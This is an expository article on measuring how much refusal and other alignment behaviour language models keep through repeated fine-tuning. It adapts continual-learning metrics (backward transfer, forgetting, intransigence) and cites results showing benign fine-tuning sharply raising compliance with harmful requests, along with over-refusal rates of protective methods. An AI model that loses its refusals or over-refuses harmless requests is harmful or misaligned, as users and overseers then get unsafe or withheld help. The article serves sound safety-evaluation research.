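# Measuring how much alignment a language model keeps through continued fine-tuning: backward transfer, forgetting and learning-curve metrics applied to refusal, honesty and values

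## How continual learning measures forgetting

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies models trained on one task after another, especially how much they retain of earlier tasks after learning later ones. Its standard measures date from 2017 and 2018, when researchers tested them on small image classifiers. Each is an average or a difference of classification accuracies.

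Large language models now go through a similar sequence. A company releases a model, and a customer trains it further on their own data, then trains it again some months later. The customer wants the model to keep its skills. The developer and most of the public also want it to keep certain behaviours that aren't usually called tasks, such as refusing to help poison someone. A measure designed for handwritten digit recognition may not be able to track such behaviours.

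### Fine-tuning, once and repeatedly

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, each a prompt with a desired answer. It adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the desired answers more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the parameters. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Both methods train only for the new answers and do nothing to preserve what the model could do before, unless someone adds old examples or a penalty for change.

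Google Cloud's documentation page *Continuous tuning* gives three reasons to fine-tune a model again: it hasn't yet learned enough from its data, new data has come in, or the customer wants to customize it further. Microsoft also lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) considers a small model on a laptop that adapts to its owner over time. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. Organizations new to the service have been unable to use it since May 7, 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

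Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, and the size of the effect depends heavily on which data is used. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) did their own safety training on the base version of Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 5,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, after which it complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. When they fine-tuned it on Python code instead, it complied with 46.4%, and when they used the sentiment of film reviews, 6.2%.

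Newer models already aligned by their developers do no better under full fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in the Llama model and from 7.27% to 63.6% in the Qwen model. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left compliance low, at 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8% and 9.09%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B after LoRA training on GSM8K, though less than after training on harmful data. All these are open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues do not settle whether the largest models are as fragile.

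### The behaviours to be kept, and how to count them

An alignment property is a behaviour that a model should keep whatever else it learns, and three such properties matter here. Refusal means declining harmful requests, such as a request for instructions for making a weapon. Honesty means not asserting what the model has reason to think false. Adherence to stated values means giving answers that follow the developer's written principles.

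Refusal has the most settled measure, the attack success rate or ASR, which is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. Guo and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal H}\mathbf 1\big[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))=\text{unsafe}\big]$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is a set of harmful requests, $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of requests, $\theta$ is the parameters of the model under test, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model's answer to request $x$. The bracket is 1 if the judge labels the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise, so a lower score is better.

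The judge in that formula is usually a judge model, a language model or classifier that labels or grades the tested model's answers, because reading thousands of them by hand is impractical. Guo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on one benchmark of harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open safety classifier, and averaged over three benchmarks. The gap between the 75.4% and the 66.0% therefore means very little, because both the judges and the questions were different.

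A model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so evaluators also report the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. They usually measure it with questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama-2 model on mathematics problems with harmful examples mixed in at a rate of one in ten, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with methods designed to protect the safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of 76.7% and an over-refusal rate of 1.3%. One protective method, which replays stored safety examples, lowered ASR to 2.3% but raised over-refusal to 14.4%. Another, which keeps the model's internal representations close to those of the safe version, had an ASR of 2.7% and an over-refusal rate of 3.0%. The two protective methods are about equal by ASR, but the model trained with replay refused nearly five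 times as many harmless requests.

### The score matrix

All the measures of continual learning start from one table. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed to train a model on $T$ tasks in order, to save it after each one, and to test every saved version on all $T$ tasks, including those it hasn't yet met. The saved versions are called checkpoints. The result is a score matrix $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on the test set of task $j$ after the model has finished training on task $i$. For three tasks it looks like this:

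| Checkpoint | Test of task 1 | Test of task 2 | Test of task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0, before the sequence | $R_{0,1}$ | $R_{0,2}$ | $R_{0,3}$ |
| M1, after task 1 | $R_{1,1}$ | $R_{1,2}$ | $R_{1,3}$ |
| M2, after task 2 | $R_{2,1}$ | $R_{2,2}$ | $R_{2,3}$ |
| M3, after task 3 | $R_{3,1}$ | $R_{3,2}$ | $R_{3,3}$ |

Each column shows how the model's score on one task changes over training. The diagonal entries $R_{1,1}$, $R_{2,2}$ and $R_{3,3}$ are the scores on each task right after the model has trained on it. Entries below the diagonal are scores on tasks the model trained on earlier, and entries above it are scores on tasks it hasn't trained on yet. The top row, which holds the scores before any fine-tuning, isn't in the original matrix because a network that starts from random weights has no learned abilities to measure. Paula and colleagues add it because a released language model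 already has many abilities before fine-tuning.

The matrix records only behaviour, so a low entry doesn't show that the model's parameters have lost the underlying knowledge. After the 100 Alpaca examples had broken their models' refusals, Guo and colleagues brought ASR back to 0% with ten safety examples, far too few to teach a model from scratch what is dangerous. They conclude that the model still recognized harmful requests but had lost the link from recognition to refusal. In continual learning, losing the knowledge and losing only its link to behaviour both count as forgetting.

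### Average accuracy, backward transfer and forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute three numbers from the matrix. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j}$$

It answers the practical question of how good the final model is, over all the tasks, and it can't tell a model that forgot a task from one that never learned it. Backward transfer, or BWT, separates the two by comparing each earlier task's final score with its score on the diagonal:

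$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\big)$$

The sum stops at $T-1$ because the model has just learned the last task and has had no time to forget it. A positive value means that later training has, on average, improved performance on the earlier tasks, and a negative value means that it has lowered it. Researchers call a large negative value catastrophic forgetting.

Forward transfer, FWT, looks the other way and asks whether earlier tasks help with a task that the model hasn't yet trained on:

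$$\mathrm{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\big(R_{j-1,j}-\bar b_j\big)$$

The term $R_{j-1,j}$ is the score on task $j$ at the last checkpoint before training on it, and $\bar b_j$ is the accuracy on that task of a network with random parameters. A random network is a useless baseline for a language model, so Paula and colleagues replace $\bar b_j$ with the released model's score, $R_{0,j}$.

In one of the original experiments, the tasks were twenty versions of handwritten digit recognition, each with the digits rotated by a different fixed angle. A single network that saw each example once ended with an average accuracy of 0.53 and a BWT of −0.08. When it made five passes over each task before moving on, accuracy fell to 0.43 and BWT to −0.40, because longer training on one angle made it forget more of the others. The method Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed stores a few old examples and blocks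 any update that would make the model worse on them. With a single pass, it reached an average accuracy of 0.86 and a BWT of +0.05. They also trained a separate small network for each task. These networks couldn't interfere with one another, so BWT was zero, but average accuracy was only 0.56. Because a model can forget nothing and still perform poorly, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use transfer to decide between models of similar average accuracy.

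These metrics give less consistent results on language models. Paula and colleagues tuned three models of about 1 billion parameters with LoRA on three tasks in turn: judging whether a central bank's statement favours higher or lower interest rates, school science questions, and arithmetic. After all three tasks, BWT was −0.193 for Google's Gemma 3 1B, −0.052 for Llama 3.2 1B and +0.030 for Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Between the second and third tasks, Gemma's BWT seems to have improved slightly, from −0.237 to −0.193, while its average accuracy on the tasks trained so far dropped from 0.487 to 0.320.

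Gemma's BWT improved after the third task even though its total loss on earlier tasks grew, because BWT is an average. After two tasks there was one earlier task, which had lost 0.237. After three tasks there were two, which had lost 0.386 together, or 0.193 on average. Someone who saw only the BWT values would have thought Gemma was recovering. BWT also leaves out the last task, which was arithmetic, and training on arithmetic lowered Gemma's arithmetic score by 0.206, to 0.136. Qwen's arithmetic score similarly fell by 0.111 during arithmetic training, after rising by 0.119 before that training began, which is forward transfer.

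### The forgetting measure and intransigence

A year later Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that backward transfer looks at two moments only, the diagonal and the end, and ignores whatever happened in between. Their forgetting measure compares the present score with the best earlier one. In the notation of the score matrix, the forgetting of task $j$ after training on task $k$ is

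$$f_j^{k}=\max_{l\in\{1,\dots,k-1\}}R_{l,j}-R_{k,j}\qquad\text{for } j<k$$

and the average over all earlier tasks is

$$F_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}f_j^{k}$$

The index $l$ runs over the earlier checkpoints, and the maximum is the highest score any of them reached on task $j$. The sign is the opposite of BWT's, so a positive $F_k$ means forgetting and lower is better. Both quantities lie between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the model is now better at the old task than at any earlier checkpoint.

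Chaudhry and colleagues give an example with four tasks. The model's score on the first task is 0.7 after training on that task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the second, third and fourth. (The paper prints the two indices of these scores in the reverse of its own order, which can puzzle a reader who checks.) Backward transfer for this task is

$$R_{4,1}-R_{1,1}=0.5-0.7=-0.2$$

which is a loss of 0.2. The forgetting measure gives

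$$f_1^{4}=\max(0.7,\,0.8,\,0.6)-0.5=0.8-0.5=0.3$$

The difference of 0.1 is the improvement from training on the second task, which training on the later tasks erased. Backward transfer would be −0.2 regardless of the two middle scores.

The 0.3 figure is reasonable if the question is how much ability the model lost during training, but less so for someone who released the model at 0.7 and wants to know how far it has fallen since. A second model that scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 starts and ends where the first does, yet its forgetting is 0.2, so the first model looks worse on this measure only because it once scored higher. Forgetting is never smaller than the loss that BWT measures, because the diagonal score is one of the candidates for the maximum. The two are equal when every task's score peaks right after the model learns it.

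Later papers vary which checkpoints the maximum covers. Chaudhry and colleagues take it over every checkpoint from the first, including those before the model has trained on task $j$. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, starts at the checkpoint where the model learns the task, as does *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026). The choice hardly matters for a network that begins with random parameters, but it can matter for a language model that was already good at a task before being trained on it, as Qwen was at arithmetic.

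A model can avoid forgetting by refusing to change, so Chaudhry and colleagues pair their measure with a second one, intransigence:

$$I_k=R_k^{*}-R_{k,k}$$

Here $R_k^{*}$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference model trained on the data of tasks 1 to $k$ all at once, and $R_{k,k}$ is the accuracy of the sequentially trained model on the same task right after learning it. A positive value means that learning in sequence lowered accuracy on the new task, and a negative value means that it helped. Training the reference model can take a lot of compute, and the definition allows an approximation.

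Reducing forgetting tends to increase intransigence, because a model whose parameters are held close to their old values forgets less but also learns less. A similar trade-off appears in the work of Alssum and colleagues, who treat safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second. One of their protective methods kept ASR at 0.2% through training on film reviews, but the model then classified 87.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 95.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) accordingly groups backward transfer and the forgetting measure under memory stability, and forward transfer and intransigence under learning plasticity, with overall performance as a third category.

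### Learning curve area

None of these numbers registers how fast a model learns. Two models may reach the same final accuracy, one after ten examples and the other after ten thousand. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, therefore test the model after every mini-batch, the small group of examples that goes into one update of the parameters. They write $a_{k,b,k}$ for the accuracy on task $k$ after the model has seen $b$ mini-batches of task $k$. Averaging over the tasks gives

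$$Z_b=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}a_{k,b,k}$$

which is the typical score on a new task after $b$ batches. The learning curve area is the mean of this curve over the first $\beta$ batches, with the starting point included:

$$\mathrm{LCA}_\beta=\frac{1}{\beta+1}\sum_{b=0}^{\beta}Z_b$$

There are $\beta+1$ terms because the count begins at $b=0$, before any training on the task. The value lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

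If a model's average scores after 0, 1, 2 and 3 batches are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, its LCA at $\beta=3$ is 2.2 divided by 4, or 0.55. A slower model that scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 reaches the same final score but has an LCA of 0.425. The measure works only for small $\beta$, because over thousands of batches the flat end of the curve would dominate the average and LCA would become another estimate of final accuracy.

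At $\beta=0$, LCA is just the score before training. Chaudhry and colleagues equate this with forward transfer. The two are similar, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also subtract a baseline and leave out the first task. LCA measures how quickly a model learns a task. Typical fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to refuse, so the same curve drawn for refusal would show how quickly that behaviour is lost.

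### What the formulas take for granted

All six formulas take accuracy as their input, and accuracy has some convenient features that alignment properties may lack. Researchers who work with classifiers seldom need to spell out these features.

Backward transfer subtracts $R_{j,j}$, which exists only if the model was trained on task $j$ during the sequence. If a firm tunes a released model on its customer mail and then on its code, it never trains refusal, so the refusal column has no diagonal entry. The forgetting measure doesn't solve this problem, because it takes its maximum over checkpoints starting at M1, after the first round of tuning, and so omits the released model's score. Guo and colleagues report that Llama-3.1 did not comply with 93.8% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 24.6% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. If a second round of tuning left the rate at 24.6%,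 the measure as written would show no forgetting.

These measures of forgetting rely on known correct answers. A picture of a seven has a known label, and Paula and colleagues scored their language models by reducing each output to an option letter or a number and comparing it with the answer key. *Riemannian Walk*, by Chaudhry and colleagues, allows measures other than accuracy, such as the overlap between a predicted and a true image region, but those also need a true answer. A response to a harmful request has no answer key, so the cell holds a judge model's rating, including any mistakes. For values, two careful people might not agree on the right label.

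The formulas also assume that a higher score is always better. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato write that "the larger these metrics, the better the model", and *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* is unusual in explicitly stating the condition on the underlying score. Attack success rate doesn't meet this condition, because a lower rate is better. With M0 in place of the missing diagonal, a rise from 6.2% to 75.4% gives a backward transfer of +69.2 points, which would normally indicate a large improvement. *NIRANTAR* (2025), a speech recognition benchmark that uses error rates, reverses the order of subtraction in backward transfer. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) has separate forgetting formulas for scores to be minimized and scores to be maximized. Changing the sign isn't enough for the forgetting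 measure of Chaudhry and colleagues, because the best earlier checkpoint is now the one with the lowest score, so the maximum must also become a minimum. For a plain refusal rate over a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, neither higher nor lower is consistently better.

Finally, all of these numbers except intransigence are averages over columns, which makes sense only if a point in one column matters about as much as a point in another. This was nearly true in the digit experiments, where each task was a ten-way classification scored in the same way. Even so, *Beyond Static Models* warns that a high average performance may mask very uneven results on the separate tasks. When the table includes alignment properties, the assumption itself becomes questionable, because a model that loses 0.30 on refusing harmful requests and gains 0.30 on arithmetic has a backward transfer of zero.

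## Laying out the scores when alignment is not one of the tasks

A released model learned to refuse harmful requests before customers had access to it, so the refusal column of the score matrix has no diagonal entry to subtract when computing backward transfer. Outsiders usually can't recover the missing score, because the developer may have trained refusal in several rounds, mixed with other goals, and seldom publishes intermediate checkpoints.

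Researchers handle this in three ways. Some score alignment at every checkpoint without counting it as a task, and subtract the released model's score. Others do the safety training themselves and count it as task 1. A third group builds the whole sequence out of alignment tasks, so each has its own diagonal entry. Two papers that both report backward transfer may therefore be subtracting different baselines.

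### Alignment as a fixed column

An evaluator can leave the sequence of tasks as it is and add one column, $a$, for an alignment test. Nobody trains the model on column $a$, but the evaluator fills it in at M0 and again after every task. With M0's score in place of the missing diagonal entry, backward transfer for this column becomes a plain change from the released model:

$$\Delta_k=R_{k,a}-R_{0,a}$$

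Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, introduced a version of this that averages over several tests. Their benchmark trains a chat model on eight tasks in turn, including Python code, German text simplification and arithmetic, with 5,000 examples of each. Its Safety Delta after task $t$ is

$$\Delta R_t^{S}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(R_{t,i}^{S}-R_{0,i}^{S}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of safety datasets, $R_{t,i}^{S}$ is the score on dataset $i$ after task $t$, and $R_{0,i}^{S}$ is the initial model's score on that dataset. Their experiments used only one safety dataset ($L = 1$). They estimated the change by having GPT-4 compare old and new answers, and it rated most of the comparisons as ties.

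General Ability Delta and Instruction Following Delta use the same formula on other test sets. After full fine-tuning on all eight tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a General Ability Delta of −2.58 points. This is the average of six changes: losses of 22.6 points in school mathematics and 10.1 in reasoning, gains of 9.8 in multilingual questions and 7.3 in reading comprehension, and two changes of less than half a point.

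Backward transfer leaves out the last task, but the change in a fixed column of alignment scores includes it. The model can lose its refusals during the last task as easily as during any other, and that loss counts in full.

The fixed columns can also move quite differently from the tasks. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B-Chat once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA:

| Training of Llama-2-13B-Chat | Backward transfer on the eight tasks | General Ability Delta |
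|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −7.0 | −13.32 |
| LoRA | −36.5 | −7.78 |

With full fine-tuning, the model forgot much less of the eight tasks but lost more of the abilities it already had. The same was true of Vicuna-13B, another open chat model. In the three 7-billion-parameter models, the method that did worse on one measure also did worse on the other. Good backward transfer on a customer's tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its earlier abilities, and there is no obvious reason to think it is better evidence for refusal than for mathematics.

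The backward transfer figures in that table aren't comparable with those in most other papers, because TRACE has an unusual divisor:

$$\mathrm{BWT}_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\big(R_{t,i}-R_{i,i}\big)$$

The sum has $t-1$ terms. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide it by $t-1$, but Wang and colleagues divide it by $t$. With eight tasks, TRACE's value is seven eighths of the original's, so −7.0 corresponds to −8.0 on the usual scale if Wang and colleagues computed it as printed. With two tasks, dividing by $t$ would halve the value. The delta formulas don't have this problem because they divide $L$ terms by $L$.

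The forgetting measure needs a change as well. Chaudhry and colleagues look for the best earlier score from M1 onwards, and for a fixed column the search has to begin at M0:

$$f_a^{k}=\max_{l\in\{0,\dots,k-1\}}R_{l,a}-R_{k,a}$$

For attack success rate, where lower is better, the corresponding formula is $R_{k,a}-\min_{l}R_{l,a}$ over the same checkpoints.

### Safety training as task 1

An evaluator who does the safety training can score the model right after it and fill in the missing entry. Alssum and colleagues use this setup to study a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The company aligns a pretrained model on its own safety data, and a user then uploads data for a second round of training. The company controls both training runs but not what the user uploads, which may include harmful examples.

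They write $\theta_0$ for the pretrained model, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for the model after safety training, and $\theta^{*}$ for the model after training on the user's data. Safety training is task 1 and the user's data is task 2. The goal is to learn task 2 while keeping

$$\mathcal L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^{*})\approx\mathcal L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on the safety data, a number that rises as the desired answers become less probable. The condition compares the final model with $\theta_{\text{safe}}$, and backward transfer does the same with test scores. With two tasks it has a single term:

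$$\mathrm{BWT}=R_{2,1}-R_{1,1}$$

This is the same subtraction as in a fixed column, because $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model that a fixed-column evaluator would call M0. $\theta_0$ is an earlier model with no safety training, not M0. An evaluator who does the safety training knows which examples taught the model to refuse and can replay some of them later. The evaluator can also test $\theta_0$ to find out how much refusal the safety training added, and so how much there was to lose.

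Alssum and colleagues' results tables list the attack success rate after task 2 but not the rate just after task 1. This omission doesn't affect the ranking of methods on one model, since every method starts from the same $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ and the missing rate cancels. Comparing losses across models, however, requires that rate. In their test on other model families, ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics left Mistral-7B with an attack success rate of 83.7% and Gemma-2B with 78.8%, but readers can't tell from the tables which model lost more alignment.

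A longer sequence can also dilute the safety result. Suppose safety training is task 1 and three customer tasks follow. Backward transfer then averages three terms, one for safety and one for each customer task except the last. If safety falls by 30 points and those two customer tasks by 2 points each, backward transfer is −11.3, which obscures the collapse in refusals. An evaluator with this layout should report the safety term separately.

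Alssum and colleagues also used 10,000 examples for safety training, probably far fewer than the developer of a commercial chat model would use. Refusals learned from so little training may be easier to lose, so released models may not show losses of the same size.

### A sequence made of alignment tasks

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a developer keeps teaching a model new preferences. The model is trained on six alignment tasks in sequence: following instructions, answering questions the way human experts do, harmlessness, helpfulness, a second safety dataset, and truthfulness. Each training example is a prompt with a preferred answer and a worse one. A judge model scores the tested model's answers from 1 to 10 against a reference answer, and the researchers also measure word overlap with the reference. Higher is better on both measures.

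Every column now has a diagonal entry and every score points in the right direction, so the formulas for average accuracy and backward transfer apply as written. Li and colleagues add a third number, average performance, which is the average accuracy on the tasks learned so far, averaged again over all $N$ checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{A_1+A_2+\dots+A_N}{N},\qquad A_k=\frac{R_{k,1}+\dots+R_{k,k}}{k}$$

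The formulas work, but they may not measure what a user of the model would want to know. Li and colleagues start from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already aligned, and none of their formulas includes its M0 score. Suppose the released model scores 80 on harmlessness, the first two tasks lower the score to 50, and the harmlessness training then raises it to 65, where it stays. Backward transfer for harmlessness is zero, yet the model scores 15 points lower than the released model. Backward transfer here measures how well a model keeps its latest alignment training. An evaluator also needs the M0 row to tell whether the model is still as well aligned as the released one.

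### Intransigence and forward transfer

Intransigence is how far a sequentially trained model falls short, on a new task, of a reference model trained on all the data at once. When a customer tunes a model on mail or code, nobody is trying to teach it a new way of refusing, so there is no intransigence to measure in the alignment column. The quantity becomes useful when the developer changes the rules. A developer might decide, for example, that a model should start answering questions about drug doses that it used to refuse. Intransigence is then the failure to take up the revised policy:

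$$I_p=R_p^{*}-R_{k,p}$$

Here $p$ is a test of the new policy, $R_{k,p}$ is the model's score on it right after training on the revision, and $R_p^{*}$ is the reference model's score.

After a change of policy, the reference model's training data contains some refusals that the developer now regards as mistakes. The evaluator has to remove or relabel those examples before training the reference model, and do the same for the old refusal test. Otherwise, a model that has learned the new policy perfectly will appear to have forgotten the old one. It therefore makes sense to measure intransigence on the test prompts whose correct answer has changed and backward transfer on the rest.

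*LifeAlign* has no reversed policies, but it has a reference model trained on all six tasks together, so a reader can calculate intransigence for the last task. The reference model scored 68.6% on truthfulness. Li and colleagues also trained a model on the tasks in sequence, with a penalty on changing important parameters. That model scored 55.1%, so its intransigence is 13.5 points.

Forward transfer is less useful here because its original baseline is a network with random parameters. On a ten-way classification, such a network gets about one answer in ten right, but a language model with random parameters produces meaningless text and can't answer questions. A judge model would probably label almost none of that text as harmful and almost none as a refusal, so the random model's attack success rate and over-refusal rate would both be close to zero, better than those of nearly every released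 model.

Using M0's score instead of the random baseline solves this, but forward transfer is then informative only if the model is later trained on the property. In a sequence of alignment tasks, it could show whether helpfulness training had made a model more or less harmless before harmlessness training began. In a fixed column, it equals $R_{k,a}-R_{0,a}$, the change from M0 that the evaluator already has.

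### Two models and six task orders

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) has unusually complete data in the fixed-column layout, so it will be the running example. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two released chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with LoRA on three tasks from TRACE: completing Python code, summarizing German news articles, and answering school science questions. They made three passes over each task's 5,000 examples, then merged the new parameters into the model before starting the next task. They ran all six possible task orders.

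They tested each model at M0, M1, M2 and M3 on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They left out its copyright questions, which reduced the set from 320 requests to 240. A 13-billion-parameter classifier, which the makers of HarmBench trained for this purpose, judged the responses. Each request is worth about 0.4 percentage points, so Mistral's 52.1% at M0 means it complied with 125 requests, and Llama's 5.8% means it complied with 14.

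These are the attack success rates, in percent, under ordinary fine-tuning:

| Model | Order of tasks | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | Change from M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | code, German, science | 52.1 | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | +24.2 |
| Mistral | science, German, code | 52.1 | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | +5.8 |
| Mistral | German, code, science | 52.1 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | +22.5 |
| Mistral | code, science, German | 52.1 | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | +21.7 |
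| Mistral | German, science, code | 52.1 | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | +15.0 |
| Mistral | science, code, German | 52.1 | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | +10.4 |
| Llama | code, German, science | 5.8 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 | +37.5 |
| Llama | science, German, code | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 | +13.8 |
| Llama | German, code, science | 5.8 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 | +46.2 |
| Llama | code, science, German | 5.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 | +27.9 |
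| Llama | German, science, code | 5.8 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 | +18.8 |
| Llama | science, code, German | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 | +22.1 |

The change is positive in all twelve rows, meaning that the model complies with more harmful requests than before. M0 has the lowest rate in every row, so the forgetting measure gives the same values as the change from M0, as long as its search for the lowest earlier rate begins at M0. If the search began at M1, Mistral trained on science, German and code would appear to have improved by 7.5 points.

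The study also covers three protective methods, all of which mix 500 stored safety examples into the data for each task. Supervised replay trains the model to give the stored answers. Distillation trains it to keep its output probabilities on those examples close to M0's. The third method combines the two. The researchers measured over-refusal only at M0 and M3, so there are no scores for the stages in between. Most runs used one random seed, with two further seeds for one of the orders.

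### What safety levels leave out

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measure forgetting on the customer's tasks as the drop from a task's best score to its final score. For safety, they list attack success rates and, under ordinary fine-tuning, the change from M0. They call the rise in attack success rate catastrophic forgetting but don't include it in their forgetting scores. The two measures have different units, but the gap between them is large. Under ordinary fine-tuning, average forgetting on the earlier tasks was at most 2.3 points, so a customer who retested only those tasks would have noticed almost nothing, while attack success rate rose by 16.6 points in Mistral and 27.7 in Llama.

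Levels alone can also misrank models by how much alignment they lost. Averaged over the six orders, Mistral ended with an attack success rate of 68.7% and Llama with 33.5%. Mistral is more dangerous to deploy, but Llama lost more of the alignment its developer had given it.

The difference between level and change is even larger for the protective methods. The released Mistral model complied with 52.1% of the requests. Averaged over three of the orders, it ended at 46.7% with distillation and 1.0% with supervised replay. Distillation aims to keep the model as it was, so it did well at retention even though the final level is poor. Supervised replay taught Mistral to refuse requests that its developer had never got it to refuse, which is closer to new safety training than to retention. An evaluator needs to report both the final level and the change, because a model that changed little may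 have started at a bad level.

Readers can do the subtraction themselves for that study, but often not for *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Bach and colleagues trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Their method computes how strongly each training example would change the parameters and trains only on examples near the middle of the range.

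For the tasks they report standard backward transfer. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct it was −4.3 points with their method and −18.5 with ordinary fine-tuning. Their full table of scores shows where these values come from. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the mathematics score fell from 76.6 right after mathematics training to 40.4 at the end, and the medical score from 59.4 to 58.5. The two losses, 36.2 and 0.9, average to about 18.5. With their method, the losses were 8.1 and 0.4. (General instructions have no test of their own, and reading comprehension came last.)

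For safety on the same model, they report an attack success rate of 6.0% with their method and 16.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, each averaged over the checkpoints and three seeds. The method clearly helped, but an average over checkpoints doesn't show whether safety is improving or getting worse. A model with rates of 5.0, 10.0, 20.0 and 31.4% after the four tasks averages 16.6%, and so does a model that recovers through the same rates in reverse. The customer receives only the last checkpoint, where the rate is 31.4% for the first model and 5.0% for the second.

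Bach and colleagues define alignment drift as the VISAGE score of the starting model, M0, minus that of the current model. To compute VISAGE, the evaluator shifts a model's parameters in random directions and averages how far the attack success rate stays below 100%. They report that after a single round of training on general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 78.5 to 65.5 with their method and to 57.0 with randomly chosen examples. VISAGE requires testing many altered copies of the model, so repeating it at every checkpoint takes a lot of computation.

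A change in attack success rate takes much less work to obtain. The paper gives M0's rate for two of its models, 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for Llama-3.1, but not for Qwen3, the model with the largest difference in backward transfer. Running the same 520 harmful requests once on Qwen3 before training would have supplied the missing rate.

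## Scoring refusal so that a change can be computed

Subtracting M0's score from a later one makes sense only if both scores measure the same thing in the same way. Researchers score refusal in four main ways, and a 10-point change means something different in each.

| Score | What the judge records | What a difference of 10 points means |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Whether the model declined | A net one request in ten moved between refusal and any other answer |
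| Attack success rate | Whether the answer was harmful | A net one request in ten moved between harmful and other answers |
| Graded harmfulness | How harmful the answer was, as a number | Depends on the scale, and a few very bad answers can equal many slightly worse ones |
| Pairwise win rate | Which of two models gave the less harmful answer, or a tie | One comparison in ten went the other way, by an unknown margin |

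### What each score records

A model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it, so the refusal rate on harmful requests isn't always 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR). In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on Alpaca and scored the same answers with two judges. The judge from the SORRY-Bench benchmark labels whether the model fulfilled the request, and Llama Guard 3 labels whether the answer is harmful. The compliance rate was generally higher than the harmfulness rate. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the two rates often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth passes over the data, harmfulness fell while compliance rose overall, so whether an evaluator using one judge reported a gain or a loss would have depended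 on which judge they used.

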